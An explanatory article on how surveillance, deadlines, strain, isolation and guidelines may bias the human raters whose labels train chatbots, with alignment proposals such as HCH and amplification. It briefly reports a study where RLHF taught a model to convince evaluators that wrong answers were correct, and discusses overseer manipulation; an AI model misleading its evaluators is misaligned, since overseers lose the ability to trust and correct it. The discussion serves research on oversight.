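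Scale AI rejected the allegations the next day, saying it discloses its practices and contributors agree to them. No regulator had established any wrongdoing when Popular AI (2026) reviewed the case a week later in *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*. But Scale's defense makes data quality a greater concern, because people adjust their behavior to monitoring they know about or suspect, while a hidden advertising pixel can't change their choices.

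It is often unclear what happens to a rater whose work fails a check. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* quotes an Outlier worker in India who compared two models' answers to the same prompt, the kind of work that reward models learn from. After about three days and $20 to $30 of earnings, the worker received an email saying they had breached a policy, and the platform suspended their account without paying them. Outlier did not answer AlgorithmWatch's specific questions. One such story can't show how often this happens, but a rater who has heard a few of them has good reason to pick whichever answer the reviewers seem likely to want.

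Outsiders know much less about which of these conditions affected which models. Google doesn't publish how many AI contractors it uses. An organizer's estimate in The Nation (2025) put the number at up to 12,000, spread over seven to ten companies, and GlobalLogic declined to comment. Noyb also names Anthropic and xAI as Outlier customers, but that doesn't show which raters, deadlines or trackers were involved in producing each company's data. Secrecy agreements keep many workers from describing their projects. It is clearer where the workers are. GIZ (2026), Germany's development agency, finds the workforce concentrated in poorer countries with high youth unemployment and weak labor protections.

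### What an audience changes

Economists and psychologists have often tested whether people act more generously when someone can see them. Bradley, Lawrence and Ferguson (2018), in *Does observability affect prosociality?*, combined 134 effects from 117 papers, with 788,164 participants. Most of the studies were experiments, in which some people chose in private and others chose where an observer could see their choice, their identity or both. The outcomes ranged from gifts of money in laboratory games to blood donation and voting.

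The average correlation between being observable and being generous was 0.141, so observation accounted for about 2% (0.141²) of the variation in generosity between people. If we assume a bell curve, as for the ultimatum game, and groups of equal size, a random member of the watched group would be more generous than a random member of the unwatched group about 58% of the time. The table applies the same conversion to the settings that made a difference.

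| Setting | Correlation | Watched person more generous |
|---|---|---|
| Only an impression of being watched | 0.100 | 56% |
| Onlookers with no other role in the study | 0.352 | 70% |
| No consequences for how others treat the person | 0.119 | 57% |
| Consequences for how others treat the person | 0.248 | 64% |
| One decision | 0.106 | 56% |
| Repeated decisions | 0.269 | 65% |
| Outside the laboratory | 0.077 | 54% |
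| In the laboratory | 0.170 | 60% |

Rating work shares some features with the settings where observation had strong effects and some with those where it had weak ones. A rater makes hundreds of decisions, and a reviewer's opinion of them may determine whether the rater has work next week. But the rater works at home and is observed through a log file that someone may or may not open. The large estimate for onlookers is based on 12 effects, and in one of those studies the onlookers stood directly behind the players. Being watched by experimenters or fellow participants had no significantly larger effect than an impression of being watched. The rows can't be added up, because when Bradley and colleagues tested the significant factors together, only repetition remained significant.

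The effect also varies widely around this average. The spread reported in the meta-analysis implies that the true correlation in a new setting could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.2 and 0.46, so in some settings watching people would make them less generous.

One experiment found a difference in that direction, but it was not statistically significant. Lange, Brick and Dewitte (2020, *Green when seen?*) published their plan before collecting data, which prevents researchers from choosing the analysis that gives the most favorable result. They asked 176 people to choose 40 times between a car and a bicycle for an imaginary trip. Choosing the bicycle meant a longer wait before the next choice, while choosing the car switched on a row of lamps that only wasted electricity. About half the participants sat in full view of a stranger who was rating music at the next desk, and a partition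 hid the others.

The watched group chose the bicycle 61.8% of the time and the hidden group 65.9%. Afterward, both groups gave about 50 cents of their fee to an environmental organization. The study could reliably detect a medium-sized effect but had only a 37% chance of detecting a small one. Even so, its margin of error runs from −0.45 to 0.15 standard deviations, which excludes the meta-analysis's average of nearly 0.3 and is far from the figure for onlookers.

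Lange and colleagues suggest that the audience may have had two opposing effects. Choosing the car ended the session sooner, so it was also the quickest way to stop being watched by the stranger. The watched group did answer faster, in 525 milliseconds against 622, but the researchers had not planned that comparison, so it is only suggestive. It is relevant to rating work because a rater who dislikes being recorded can finish sooner by clicking faster.

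Observers can affect risk-taking too, at least among young people. In *Peer Influence on Risk Taking, Risk Preference, and Risky Decision Making*, Gardner and Steinberg (2005) had 306 people play a driving game either alone or with two people their own age watching. Teenagers took far more risks when peers were present, but peers made little difference to people over 24. Unlike tracking software, the peers could also call out advice.

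None of these outcomes is very close to choosing between two chatbot answers, which, unlike donating, costs the person no money. The closest comparison in the meta-analysis is a set of ten effects in which people only stated an intention to help. The correlation for those effects was 0.081, with a margin of error that included zero. Watched raters may lean toward the kinder or more proper-sounding answer, but the evidence suggests at most a small lean, and no published experiment has looked for one among raters.

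### What monitoring does to effort and honesty

Employers record keystrokes to get better work and less cheating, and studies of ordinary employees test whether monitoring has such effects. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes* (Ravid et al., 2023) combined 94 samples totaling 23,461 people and found no evidence that monitoring improved performance. Monitored workers reported more stress regardless of how they were monitored, although they viewed monitoring more favorably when it was open and less intrusive.

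Monitoring can work very well in some cases even when its average effect is zero. *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2015) studied 392 American restaurants that installed software to flag suspicious transactions, such as a waiter canceling a bill after the customer had paid in cash. Theft fell by about a fifth and revenue rose by about 7%, mainly because the existing staff changed how they worked.

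Thiel and colleagues found the reverse in *Stripped of Agency*, a 2021 study of monitoring and rule-breaking. They gave about 200 employees tasks to do and told half of them that they were under electronic surveillance. That half cheated more when given the chance. The researchers argue that people under surveillance feel less responsible for their conduct because somebody else has taken charge of it. The effect was weaker when people felt they were treated fairly.

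The restaurant software detected specific offenses that leave a record, and the staff knew what those were. General surveillance gives people fewer specific behaviors to correct and makes them more resentful. If this difference explains why the two studies' results differ, monitoring on a rating platform should be good at preventing behavior it can detect, such as answering before the text has loaded. It can't detect whether a rater who spent the full ten minutes thought about the question.

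Pasting in a chatbot's answer is one offense that software can detect, and it is probably common. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) hired several dozen people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarize medical abstracts. The researchers recorded keystrokes, ran the summaries through a program trained to recognize machine-written text, and estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model.

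*Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2023), a larger follow-up by the same group and several colleagues, put the share at around 30% when workers were given no instructions about chatbots. Asking them not to use one and disabling copy and paste cut that by about half. The machine-assisted summaries were good but resembled one another more than the human ones did. That makes them less useful to a developer who pays for human data to learn how people differ, even if every summary is excellent.

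Both studies are from 2023, when chatbots were less capable and fewer people used them, and both concern writing. Chatbot use is harder to detect in comparisons, because a click on "answer B" has none of the traces a model can leave in a summary it writes. A rater with a deadline and no training in pharmacology could easily show both answers about lisinopril to a chatbot and record its choice. Nobody has published a figure for how often that happens on the large platforms.

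Sometimes the person doing the work isn't the one the platform hired. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI training work, including Outlier accounts. After a sale, the platform's records still show the seller's nationality, language and qualifications, so a developer who pays for the opinions of Austrians, for example, may get those of someone elsewhere. This makes the identity checks and keystroke logs easier to justify than many of their critics acknowledge, though it doesn't settle whether all 19 trackers are necessary.

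### What hurry changes

Time limits obviously reduce accuracy. It is harder to tell whether they also shift people's values, but there is something to learn from how the best-known experiment on that question went wrong. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed*, Rand, Greene and Nowak (2012) had people decide how much of their own money to put into a common pot that would benefit the group at their expense. Those who had to decide within ten seconds gave more than those who had to wait. The researchers concluded that people's first impulse is to cooperate.

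Bouwmeester and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment in 21 laboratories for a *Registered Replication Report*. When they counted only the people who obeyed the time limits, the hurried group gave about 10 percentage points more, much as in the original. But about two-thirds of the hurried group had missed the ten-second deadline, and when everyone was included, the difference vanished (−0.37 points). The people who answered within ten seconds were already more generous, or had understood the game differently, so the time limit had not made them give more.

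If a platform sets a deadline for ratings and discards late answers or drops slow raters, its dataset will overrepresent people who decide quickly. The ratings can then differ from what the whole group would have given, even if the deadline changed nobody's mind. A developer who compared fast labels with slow ones would find a real difference, but could easily mistake it for an effect of haste on individual raters.

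There is better evidence that hurry changes which information people use. Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1988), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, recorded what people looked at while they chose between gambles. Under time pressure people first worked faster, and under more severe pressure they looked at less information and concentrated on what seemed most important. When raters compare chatbot answers, they can see length, layout and a confident tone at a glance, but they need time to find a false claim in the fourth paragraph. Hurried raters probably all give more weight to the visible qualities, which would bias their ratings in the same direction.

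In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) gave people between three and ten minutes to judge whether a model's answer was correct. Rachael Sawyer also had ten minutes. After RLHF, the model was no better at the tasks, but it was better at convincing people that its answers were correct. The rate at which they accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about a long text and by 18.3% on programming problems. The study had no comparison group with unlimited time, so it doesn't show how much of the increase the time limit caused.

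### Strain that many raters share

Hurry affects a rater for the length of a task. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, whose formula for labels that depend on the rater's condition appeared earlier, propose that weeks of stressful or upsetting work may also change what raters reward. A *rater state shift*, in their terms, is a systematic and lasting change in the rater's state caused by the conditions of the work and the pressures around it. It becomes a *rater state confound* when it affects the label, so that the recorded preference reflects the rater's condition instead of a stable judgment about the answers. If many raters shift together because they share a vendor, a schedule and a stream of disturbing material, the result is *correlated rater state bias*.

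The paper also predicts that strained raters will prefer replies that acknowledge feelings at once, validate them unconditionally and delay suggesting professional help. People tend to use their own feelings as evidence of how good something is, and people in distress seek closeness and reassurance. The paper calls this pattern "survival level emotional authenticity". A model trained on such preferences would respond to a message about a bereavement with much warmth and little advice, but would be no warmer than other models when answering a factual question, such as the boiling point of ethanol.

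Strain could affect raters' comparisons in two ways. Vendors may move the same people between safety labeling, where they read about abuse and violence, and preference ranking, so that the effects of the labeling carry over into the ranking. If so, a rater's earlier assignments should predict the shift in their rankings. Or the ranking may itself be distressing, since some of the prompts come from people who describe self-harm or crisis. In that case, the shift should grow within a session as the rater reads more upsetting prompts.

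The paper makes five predictions. The most direct is that a rater's preference for unconditionally validating answers rises steadily with accumulated exposure to disturbing material. Only companies have the records to check that. The other four concern finished models:

- The warm pattern should be strongest on prompts about trauma and loneliness and weakest on neutral ones.
- Models whose raters worked under different conditions should differ most on distressing prompts and resemble one another on neutral ones.
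- Affected models should validate much more than they redirect.
- On ambiguous prompts, such as a message that hints at suicidal thoughts, affected models should lean toward offering support where others give a formulaic refusal.

To look for these signs from outside, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose giving models 200 prompts, 50 in each of four categories: trauma, loneliness, neutral facts, and the border between support and safety. Each model would answer every prompt at least five times. Software would then measure features of the replies, such as how early the first validating sentence comes and the ratio of validation to redirection. This ratio is (V + 1)/(R + 1), where V is the number of validating sentences and R is the number of sentences that point to resources or solutions. A reply with four validating sentences and one redirecting sentence scores 2.5, and a reply with equal numbers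 of each scores 1.

Nobody has yet carried out this audit, so the hypothesis is untested. The evidence behind it is also indirect, as the paper says. The documented psychological strain comes mostly from content moderation and safety labeling, where people look at violent and abusive material all day. Much less public evidence exists about people who rank chatbot answers. Sawyer's case suggests that the two jobs can overlap, since she rated Gemini's output and also flagged violent text, but public sources don't show how many raters do both or whether one kind of work affects the other.

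The planned pilot would not close that gap. It compares three successive versions of Tulu 3, an openly available model, to test whether the measurements are reliable and whether they vary with the type of prompt and the stage of training. The preference ratings for Tulu 3's new comparisons came from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, not people. If the warm pattern grows stronger after training on those ratings, the pilot will show that an AI judge can pass on a preference for warmth. It could not establish where GPT-4o's preference came from, and a company may simply have wanted a warm product.

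The predicted direction of the shift is the weakest part of the argument. Exhausted people might seek comfort in the answers they rate, but they might equally lose patience with effusive ones and reward short ones. Someone who has read a hundred messages about self-harm may become numb to the next. The general claim that shared strain can tilt many labels the same way would hold in all these cases, but the specific claim about warmth would fail if raters became impatient or numb.

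A company could test the general claim fairly cheaply by randomly assigning raters to a stretch of disturbing or neutral material, then giving them all the same ordinary comparisons. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest controlled studies of this sort, with ethical review because the studies could harm people who have already suffered trauma. Companies that already rotate staff between the two kinds of work may have much of the data in their logs. The usual test of a reward model would miss the problem. It checks whether the model predicts comparisons kept out of its training, but those come from the same strained raters, so a model that had learned the bias perfectly would score well.

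### Whose judgment a guideline records

Deadlines, trackers and strain affect raters' answers more or less by accident, but guidelines and quality scores are meant to change them. Research on *accountability*, the expectation of having to justify oneself to someone, gives some idea of how this happens. In *Accountability and Complexity of Thought*, Tetlock (1983) asked people for their views on issues such as capital punishment and told some of them they would have to explain those views to another person. People who knew that the listener was liberal or conservative shifted their stated opinions toward the listener's. Those who didn't know the listener's views reasoned in a more complex way, weighing more considerations on both sides.

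In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the later research and reached a similar conclusion. Being answerable for a judgment makes people think harder mainly when they find out before forming an opinion, when they don't know the audience's views, and when the audience cares about accuracy and about how people reach their judgments. Many people who know what the audience wants to hear will say it.

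Raters who are scored usually know, or are trying to work out, what their audience wants. The guidelines state it, and raters score higher when they agree with a reviewer or with other raters. In the union survey, workers complained that the standards for evaluating them were unclear. Not knowing what an audience wants can encourage careful thought, but raters who risk having their accounts suspended are more likely to guess at the accepted answer.

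For much of the work, the developer is paying for judgments that follow its guidelines. If raters are asked which answer is more helpful and given no further instruction, one will reward brevity and another thoroughness, and their disagreement will reflect their different understandings of "helpful" more than the quality of the answers. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues (2022) deliberately let raters of an early Anthropic assistant apply their own understanding of "helpful" and "harmless". The company's researchers and its raters agreed on only about 63% of comparisons, when chance would have given 50%. Guidelines make judgments comparable, and checks against them expose raters who click at random.

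These conditions also change whose values the labels contain. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes the training of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness while they were producing training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first when they later evaluated the finished models. A conscientious contractor whose own values stayed the same would have approved a useful answer that could do harm in the first phase and rejected it in the second.

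The paper acknowledges that the contractors' preferences shaped the model, as did those of the researchers who wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases. A guideline puts the company's values into the label only in the cases it clearly covers. In other cases, the rater may rely on a personal view or guess what the reviewer would say, and the dataset does not distinguish these labels from those based on the guideline.

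What counts as distortion depends on the developer's aim. If the aim is to apply the company's rules, the baseline is the label that the people who wrote the rules would give with plenty of time. A developer can measure the gap by having them label a sample carefully, and quality scores that pull raters toward those labels improve the data. If the aim is to learn what people value, no such reference labels exist. A score that rewards agreement then removes the differences the developer was trying to measure, and an honest rater with an unusual opinion looks the same as a careless one.

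## People who judge alone: isolation experiments and proposals for isolated overseers

Raters who work at home can go a whole day without company. No published experiment seems to have tested whether this changes which chatbot answers they prefer, but psychologists have measured how several hours alone affect other judgments. Their results also bear on AI alignment proposals for oversight by people who would each work alone on a small piece of a problem.

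### Four hours in a room

*Acute isolation is associated with increased reward seeking and reward learning* (Tomova, Towner and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on 40 people aged 16 to 19 in Cambridge, England. Each participant came in three times, first for an ordinary test session that served as the baseline. On each of the other two visits, they spent three and a half to four hours alone in a room with an armchair, a desk, a stocked fridge and a roof window. On one of these visits, they handed over their phones and laptops and passed the time with puzzles, homework or nail polish. On the other, they kept their devices and could contact anyone they liked, which they did about 47% of the time, mostly by messaging. About half the participants had the visit without devices first.

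The researchers wanted sociable people, so they turned away anyone who lived alone, scored high on a loneliness questionnaire or had fewer than two close friends. The table shows how participants' own ratings had changed after three hours alone, in standard deviations (SD).

| Rating | No contact | Online contact |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | up 1.04 SD | up 0.63 SD |
| Boredom | up 1.45 SD | up 0.65 SD |
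| Positive mood | down 0.74 SD | down 0.74 SD |
| Negative mood | no detectable change | no detectable change |

After each session, participants played a button-pressing game that measured how much they wanted rewards. It began with a calibration, in which they pressed a button with one index finger as often as they could in ten seconds. A hard round then required 80% of that number and an easy round 40%, so someone who had managed 60 presses needed 48 or 24. Each of the 48 rounds went as follows:

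1. A screen showed whether the round was hard or easy, whether it paid one point or four, and whether the winner would see pictures of people or of landscapes.
2. The participant decided, with no time limit, whether to play.
3. A participant who said yes had ten seconds to fill a bar by pressing the button.
4. If the bar filled, the screen showed the points, worth two pence each, along with one or four pictures.

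Participants decided faster after isolation without contact than at baseline (p < 0.001) or after isolation with online contact (p = 0.011). Tomova and colleagues treat quick decisions as a sign of stronger wanting. They had also planned to analyze what participants decided, but the decisions varied too little. Participants agreed to play 73% of the rounds, and 15 of the 40 agreed to every round in at least one session. This happened in ten sessions at baseline and nine after each kind of isolation.

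This gap is important for training data because a reward model learns from which answer a rater picked, and ordinarily not from how fast they picked it. If isolation only makes people quicker to choose what they would have chosen anyway, the labels are the same. The experiment found no change in choices, though it can't rule one out.

In a second game, which tested learning, participants chose between two slot machines. One paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the machines swapped odds every seven turns without warning. After the first swap, people who had been without contact were about 10 percentage points less likely to keep choosing the previously better machine than at baseline, and 8 points less likely than in the online session. They showed no such advantage after later swaps, and their overall accuracy did not differ detectably between sessions.

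The researchers also fitted a mathematical model of learning to the choices. In its simplest form, a person updates an estimate of what a machine is worth after every turn:

new estimate = old estimate + η × (result − old estimate)

The learning rate η determines how much the latest result counts. If the old estimate is 0.5 and the machine pays out (a result of 1), a learning rate of 0.2 moves the estimate to 0.6 and a rate of 0.6 moves it to 0.8. Tomova and colleagues found moderate evidence that learning rates were higher after isolation without contact than at baseline. After both kinds of isolation, participants also learned more from negative social feedback, which in this game meant seeing a neutral face instead of the smile they had hoped for.

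A high learning rate was useful in the slot-machine game because the machines kept changing, but in stable conditions it makes people overreact to single events. A rater whose only contact with colleagues is a reviewer's score might change their whole approach after one bad mark, though this is a guess based on how people played the game.

### Threat and risk

The same participants also took a test of how people learn to fear something. In *Increased threat learning after social isolation in human adolescents*, Towner, Thomas and colleagues (2024) showed them two colored shapes, playing a metallic screech half the time with the first and never with the second. After both kinds of isolation, including the one in which they messaged friends for half the afternoon, participants found the first shape more unpleasant and more worrying than they had at baseline. Their skin conductance, which rises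 with sweating, also stayed somewhat higher after the screeches stopped.

*Social isolation impacts risk perception but not peer influence in mid-adolescence* (Thomas, Towner and colleagues, 2025) describes the task in the project that was most like rating work. Participants rated how risky various situations were, saw the average rating of other young people, and could then revise their own. They judged the situations less risky after isolation without contact than after isolation with online contact. Isolation did not affect how far they moved toward other people's ratings.

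If isolation shifted raters the same way, they would pass dangerous advice as safe more often. But the researchers added the hypothesis about risk after registering their plan, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it. It is also somewhat at odds with the threat result, since the same hours alone made participants more anxious about a noise but less concerned about hazards in general. Blakemore (2026) reviews the project in *The developing adolescent brain*, accepts both findings and concludes that isolation makes people more responsive to reward, more watchful for threats and more permissive about risk.

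### Loneliness, boredom and confinement

During their four hours in a small room, participants were bored and confined as well as alone, and they knew that a researcher could watch them through a live camera. The two isolation sessions used the same room for the same length of time, so confinement can't explain the differences between them, which include the faster decisions and the lower risk ratings. Access to a phone presumably explains them. But a phone provides music and video as well as contact with friends, and boredom rose more than twice as much without one, so the differences may not be due to social contact alone.

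An exploratory analysis of 40 people offers weak evidence at best that loneliness mattered more than boredom. Participants whose loneliness differed most between the two isolation sessions also differed most in how fast they accepted hard, well-paid rounds with pictures of people (r = −0.45). There was no such relationship for rounds with landscapes, or for boredom or mood.

Effects that followed both kinds of isolation, such as the stronger reaction to threat, are harder to interpret. The baseline visit involved neither isolation nor an afternoon indoors, and it always came first, so participants had already seen the tasks when they returned. Tomova and colleagues found no effect of session order on reaction times, but they recommend varying the order of all three visits in future studies.

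The experiment also compares people who have just been without company with people who have not, rather than comparing judging alone with judging in company. Gardner and Steinberg's driving game, described earlier, made the second comparison and found that teenagers took fewer risks alone than with friends watching. Both findings can be true, because an afternoon alone creates a need for company that a few minutes without an audience does not.

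Experiments that isolate adults have so far measured their need for company more than their judgment. *Acute social isolation causes midbrain craving responses similar to hunger* (2020), an earlier study led by Livia Tomova, kept adults alone for ten hours and found that pictures of people socializing then produced brain activity resembling a hungry person's response to pictures of food. Stijovic and colleagues (2023), in *Homeostatic regulation of energetic arousal during acute social isolation*, found that eight hours alone made women less energetic and more tired, about as much as eight hours without food. Adults may also be less affected than teenagers, since according to Blakemore, isolation affects the brain's reward system in rodents most during adolescence.

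### Weeks indoors

The pandemic lockdowns of 2020 isolated adults for much longer. In *Decision-Making and Risk-Propensity Changes during and after the COVID-19 Pandemic Lockdown*, Zivi, Sdoia and colleagues (2023) followed up to 477 people in Italy between late March and mid-May 2020 and tested up to 167 of them again in September. Participants did two standard tasks online. In the balloon task, each key press inflates a balloon and adds points, but the balloon can burst at any moment and wipe out that round's points. In the card task, a player draws 100 cards from four decks, two of which give many points at first but lose points in the long run.

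As the lockdown went on, participants took fewer risks, pumping the balloon less. Their card choices also became somewhat worse, although that trend was significant in only one of two analyses. People who said the lockdown had affected them badly chose worse cards than the others, and four months later they were also more cautious with the balloon.

The affected group was more cautious with the balloon but drew more from the risky decks, so a simple rise or fall in appetite for risk during lockdown can't explain both results. Zivi and colleagues point out that the group earned less in both tasks, because pumping a bit more usually pays and drawing from the risky decks doesn't. They suspect that these people had become worse at learning from results, whereas the Cambridge teenagers had, if anything, become better at it.

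The Italian study had no measurements from before the lockdown, and participation was uneven, with only 27 people in one of the weeks. In a Scottish study that Zivi and colleagues describe, participants improved steadily at every task over 13 weeks, but this could be because they recovered as restrictions eased or only because they had practiced.

Lockdown is also a poor proxy for solitude. Many Italians spent it with their families, afraid of a disease and worried about money. Stress alone could explain some of the caution. In *Cortisol shifts financial risk preferences* (2014), Kandasamy and colleagues gave volunteers the stress hormone cortisol for eight days, without isolating them, and the volunteers became more averse to financial risk. A single dose had no such effect. How long stress lasts may therefore matter as much as what kind it is, and an experiment that lasts an afternoon may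 poorly predict the effects of months of work.

Crews at polar stations and on simulated space missions are confined together, so studying them helps separate the effects of confinement from those of solitude. Sandal, van de Vijver and Smith (2018), in *Psychological Hibernation in Antarctica*, followed 27 people through about ten months at Concordia, a research station on the Antarctic plateau. In midwinter, participants reported using nearly every coping strategy less, from actively solving problems to comforting themselves. Zivi and colleagues describe a similar emotional flatness in their Italian participants and think it explains the poor choices, since people normally rely on gut feelings to avoid a bad deck.

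People also reacted very differently to isolation. *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission to Mars* (Basner and colleagues, 2014) studied six men who spent 520 days in a mock spacecraft in Moscow. Two of them accounted for 85% of the conflicts the crew reported, while two others showed no signs of distress. If raters vary this much, part of any effect of isolation would be random error rather than shared bias.

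### What carries over to a rater at home

The situation of a rater at home with a phone is much closer to the Cambridge session with online contact than to the one without. With online contact, participants made decisions about as quickly as at baseline. Their risk ratings in the session without it were low only relative to the session with it. The heightened reaction to threat persisted with online contact, so it is the most likely of the results to apply to raters, although the threat tested was a screeching noise.

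Other differences make it hard to predict even the direction of an effect, so a developer who wanted to correct for isolation would not know whether to adjust the safety labels up or down. Raters are mostly adults who chose the work and can see friends during breaks, but they may also do it every day for a year. The Cambridge researchers excluded lonely people, whereas a platform offering solitary work from home may attract some. Tomova and colleagues note that chronic loneliness and a passing feeling of loneliness can have opposite effects on social behavior. Four hours alone lowered teenagers' estimates of risk, while weeks of lockdown made adults more cautious.

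### A tree of people who never meet

Alignment theorists became interested in solitary judgment because they wanted a definition of good judgment precise enough to train an AI on. The researcher Paul Christiano proposed one in *Humans Consulting HCH* (2016). Suppose a person has a machine that answers any question exactly as that person would answer it if they also had the machine. The person can then consult a copy of themselves, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano called this process HCH, a recursive abbreviation of "Humans Consulting HCH".

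Someone at the top of the tree might have to decide whether a city should build a bridge. They ask one copy what it would cost, another how many people would use it, and a third what would happen to the ferry workers. The copy working on the cost asks other copies about steel prices and past overruns. Each copy has limited time, perhaps an hour, and sees only its own question and the answers that come back. Nobody could build this tree because it would need perfect imitation and an unlimited supply of copies. Christiano called it "pretty problematic" but still considered it the best precise model of a person's enlightened judgment.

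The appeal was partly philosophical. The alignment researcher Beth Barnes explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that one way to define a good answer is as the one a person would give with more time to think and more resources. This definition is close to the baseline of reflective judgment. HCH replaces an open-ended period of thought with many short ones that a developer can record.

It also suggested a way to train systems on questions too hard for any one person to judge. In *iterated distillation and amplification*, a developer trains a model to imitate a person answering small questions, then gives the person several copies of the model as assistants. Together they can answer somewhat harder questions. The developer trains a new model on those answers and repeats the process, without the person ever having to judge more than they can handle.

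Small tasks also offered some protection against manipulation. William Saunders (2018), in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, describes a "low-bandwidth" version in which the overseer sees too little text at a time for it to contain a misleading argument. However, the overseer then lacks the context that people normally use to tell whether something is wrong.

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Saunders, Rachbach and colleagues at Ought (2020), a nonprofit research group, tested how much people can do without context. They wrote short arguments for true and false claims about movie reviews. Each participant judged whether a single step of an argument held up, without seeing the review or the other steps. This method caught some of the false claims, because their arguments contained a step that looked implausible by itself. But participants often disagreed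 about whether a step was valid, and the researchers called the method brittle even for arguments of a few steps.

Nobody seems to have tested the combination of isolation and missing context that people in an HCH tree would face. Ought's participants worked without context, but they went home after the experiment. The teenagers in the Cambridge study were kept alone and could read as much as they liked.

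The tree's structure makes a shared bias especially troublesome. Suppose a plan has ten steps, and a different copy of the person estimates each step's chance of failing. In ordinary life the person would say 5% for each step, which gives the plan a 40% chance of failing somewhere (1 − 0.95^10). If half the copies say 4% and half say 6%, the errors cancel and the plan's estimated chance of failing is still about 40%. But every copy is the same person in the same kind of room, so being alone may bias them all in the same direction. If it lowers all ten estimates to 4%, the plan's estimate falls to 34%, and no copy is in a position to notice.

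### Wei Dai's objection and the replies

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about alignment, raised a broader version of this problem in *Three AI Safety Related Ideas* in December 2018. Dai argued that researchers who worry that an AI will behave badly in unfamiliar situations should expect the same of people, rather than assume that humans are safe and then try to prove that a system built out of humans is safe too. Dai added that researchers should ask whether their own designs make people's judgment worse.

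Dai's remedy was to appeal to *idealized humans*, such as a computer emulation of a person's brain living in a familiar, safe and supportive virtual environment with other people for company. Dai did not discuss solitary overseers in the post, but if familiar surroundings and other people help keep judgment sound, someone who answers fragments of questions alone in a bare room has lost much of that protection.

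Such emulations would take far too much computing power to run, so Dai suggested a compromise. The AI's final goal would refer to what a group of idealized people would conclude, and in the meantime the AI would learn from actual people as the best available evidence. If the actual people later became corrupted, a capable enough AI could stop relying on them. Developers who applied this idea to ratings would treat a label as evidence of what someone would think under good conditions, and would give it less weight when the conditions were bad. They would also need a record of the conditions, which they seldom keep.

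One commenter thought Dai had the danger backwards, arguing that reflection leads people astray and gut feeling stops them, as when a grand theory implies that a class of people should be killed and they feel that this is wrong. Dai answered that instincts develop from a narrow range of experience and can't be trusted outside it. For example, few people have an instinct about whether a player may switch off a computer game that has accidentally evolved creatures that seem to be conscious, or whether it helps to save the game first if nobody will ever resume it. Dai later suggested treating intuition and reflection as checks on each other.

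Another commenter said they would often trust real people experiencing a situation over idealized people reasoning about it in comfort. Christiano replied that idealized people need not stay comfortable, because the point of the idealization is that they can choose whatever experiences they consider best for reaching correct views. The commenter accepted this but objected that an idealized person would presumably decline to be waterboarded, even where knowing what it is like would matter to the decision.

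Christiano's reply is more convincing for the thought experiment than for anything a company could do, because a paid rater can't ask for a week of normal life before the next comparison. Even in the thought experiment, the person has to decide which experiences would help after the setting has already affected them, and someone who has stopped missing other people may not think to ask to see them.

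Christiano also conceded that some idealizations unavoidably "break" the person. He credited Vladimir Slepnev with pointing out that an idealized person might conclude that they were probably living in a simulation and behave differently as a result. They could reasonably wonder whether the bridge existed, or try to work out what the people running the simulation wanted to hear. He credited Dai with pointing out that the idealized person might serve their own interests instead of those of the real person they stood for. Players in the ultimatum game experiments changed their choices after finding out much less about their situation, only that an AI would learn from them.

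In the same comment, Christiano distinguished people's role as overseers, who train the AI, from their role as users, whom the finished AI serves. The second commenter had hoped that training could rid the overseers of the problems Dai described. Christiano thought that training would help, but that most of these weaknesses could not be removed and that developers should use people in ways that tolerate them. Trained specialists cannot replace the users, because the AI is supposed to find out what the users themselves want.

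### Judging after a discussion

If solitude can affect judgment, a developer might let raters talk to one another. In *Many heads are more utilitarian than one*, Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami (2022) measured how group discussion affects moral judgments. People judged dilemmas in which someone breaks a moral rule to benefit a larger number of people, first privately, then in groups of four or five that had to agree on an answer, and then privately again. The groups accepted rule-breaking for the greater good more readily than their members had beforehand, but the members moved back toward their earlier views when they judged alone again.

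In a second, online experiment, participants also reported less anxiety during and after the discussion. The researchers suggest that being in a group reduces the stress of approving something unpleasant. Members may also feel less responsible for a joint decision, as the dictators who shared the job of training an algorithm apparently did. The group's answer looks calmer and better if it comes from reduced stress, but evasive if it comes from a reduced sense of responsibility.

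Language models shift in the same direction. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, had six models judge dilemmas alone and after discussion in pairs or threes. In dilemmas about harming someone directly to help others, all six rated the harm as more acceptable after discussion. Replacing a panel of human raters with a panel of AI judges would not avoid the problem.

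A group can influence people's judgments without making an argument. In *Social Influence on Risk Perception During Adolescence*, Knoll, Magis-Weinberg and colleagues (2015) had 563 people rate the riskiness of everyday situations, see a rating attributed to teenagers or adults, and rate again. Every age group moved toward the rating it saw. According to PsyPost's *Teenagers shape each other's views on how risky a situation is*, people aged 26 to 59 moved 8% toward the adults' rating, and those aged 15 to 18 moved 19%. Science of Intelligence's *Are we taking riskier decisions in the presence of others?* describes a version of the balloon task in which the behavior of virtual companions also influenced how much risk people took.

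Raters could exchange reasons without sharing a room. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues had small groups in Britain write their opinions on political questions. A language model drafted a statement for the group, the members criticized it, and the model revised it. Participants often changed their views and moved closer together. An HCH tree can't provide this kind of correction, however many copies it contains, because a person consulting copies of themselves never hears from anyone who disagrees.

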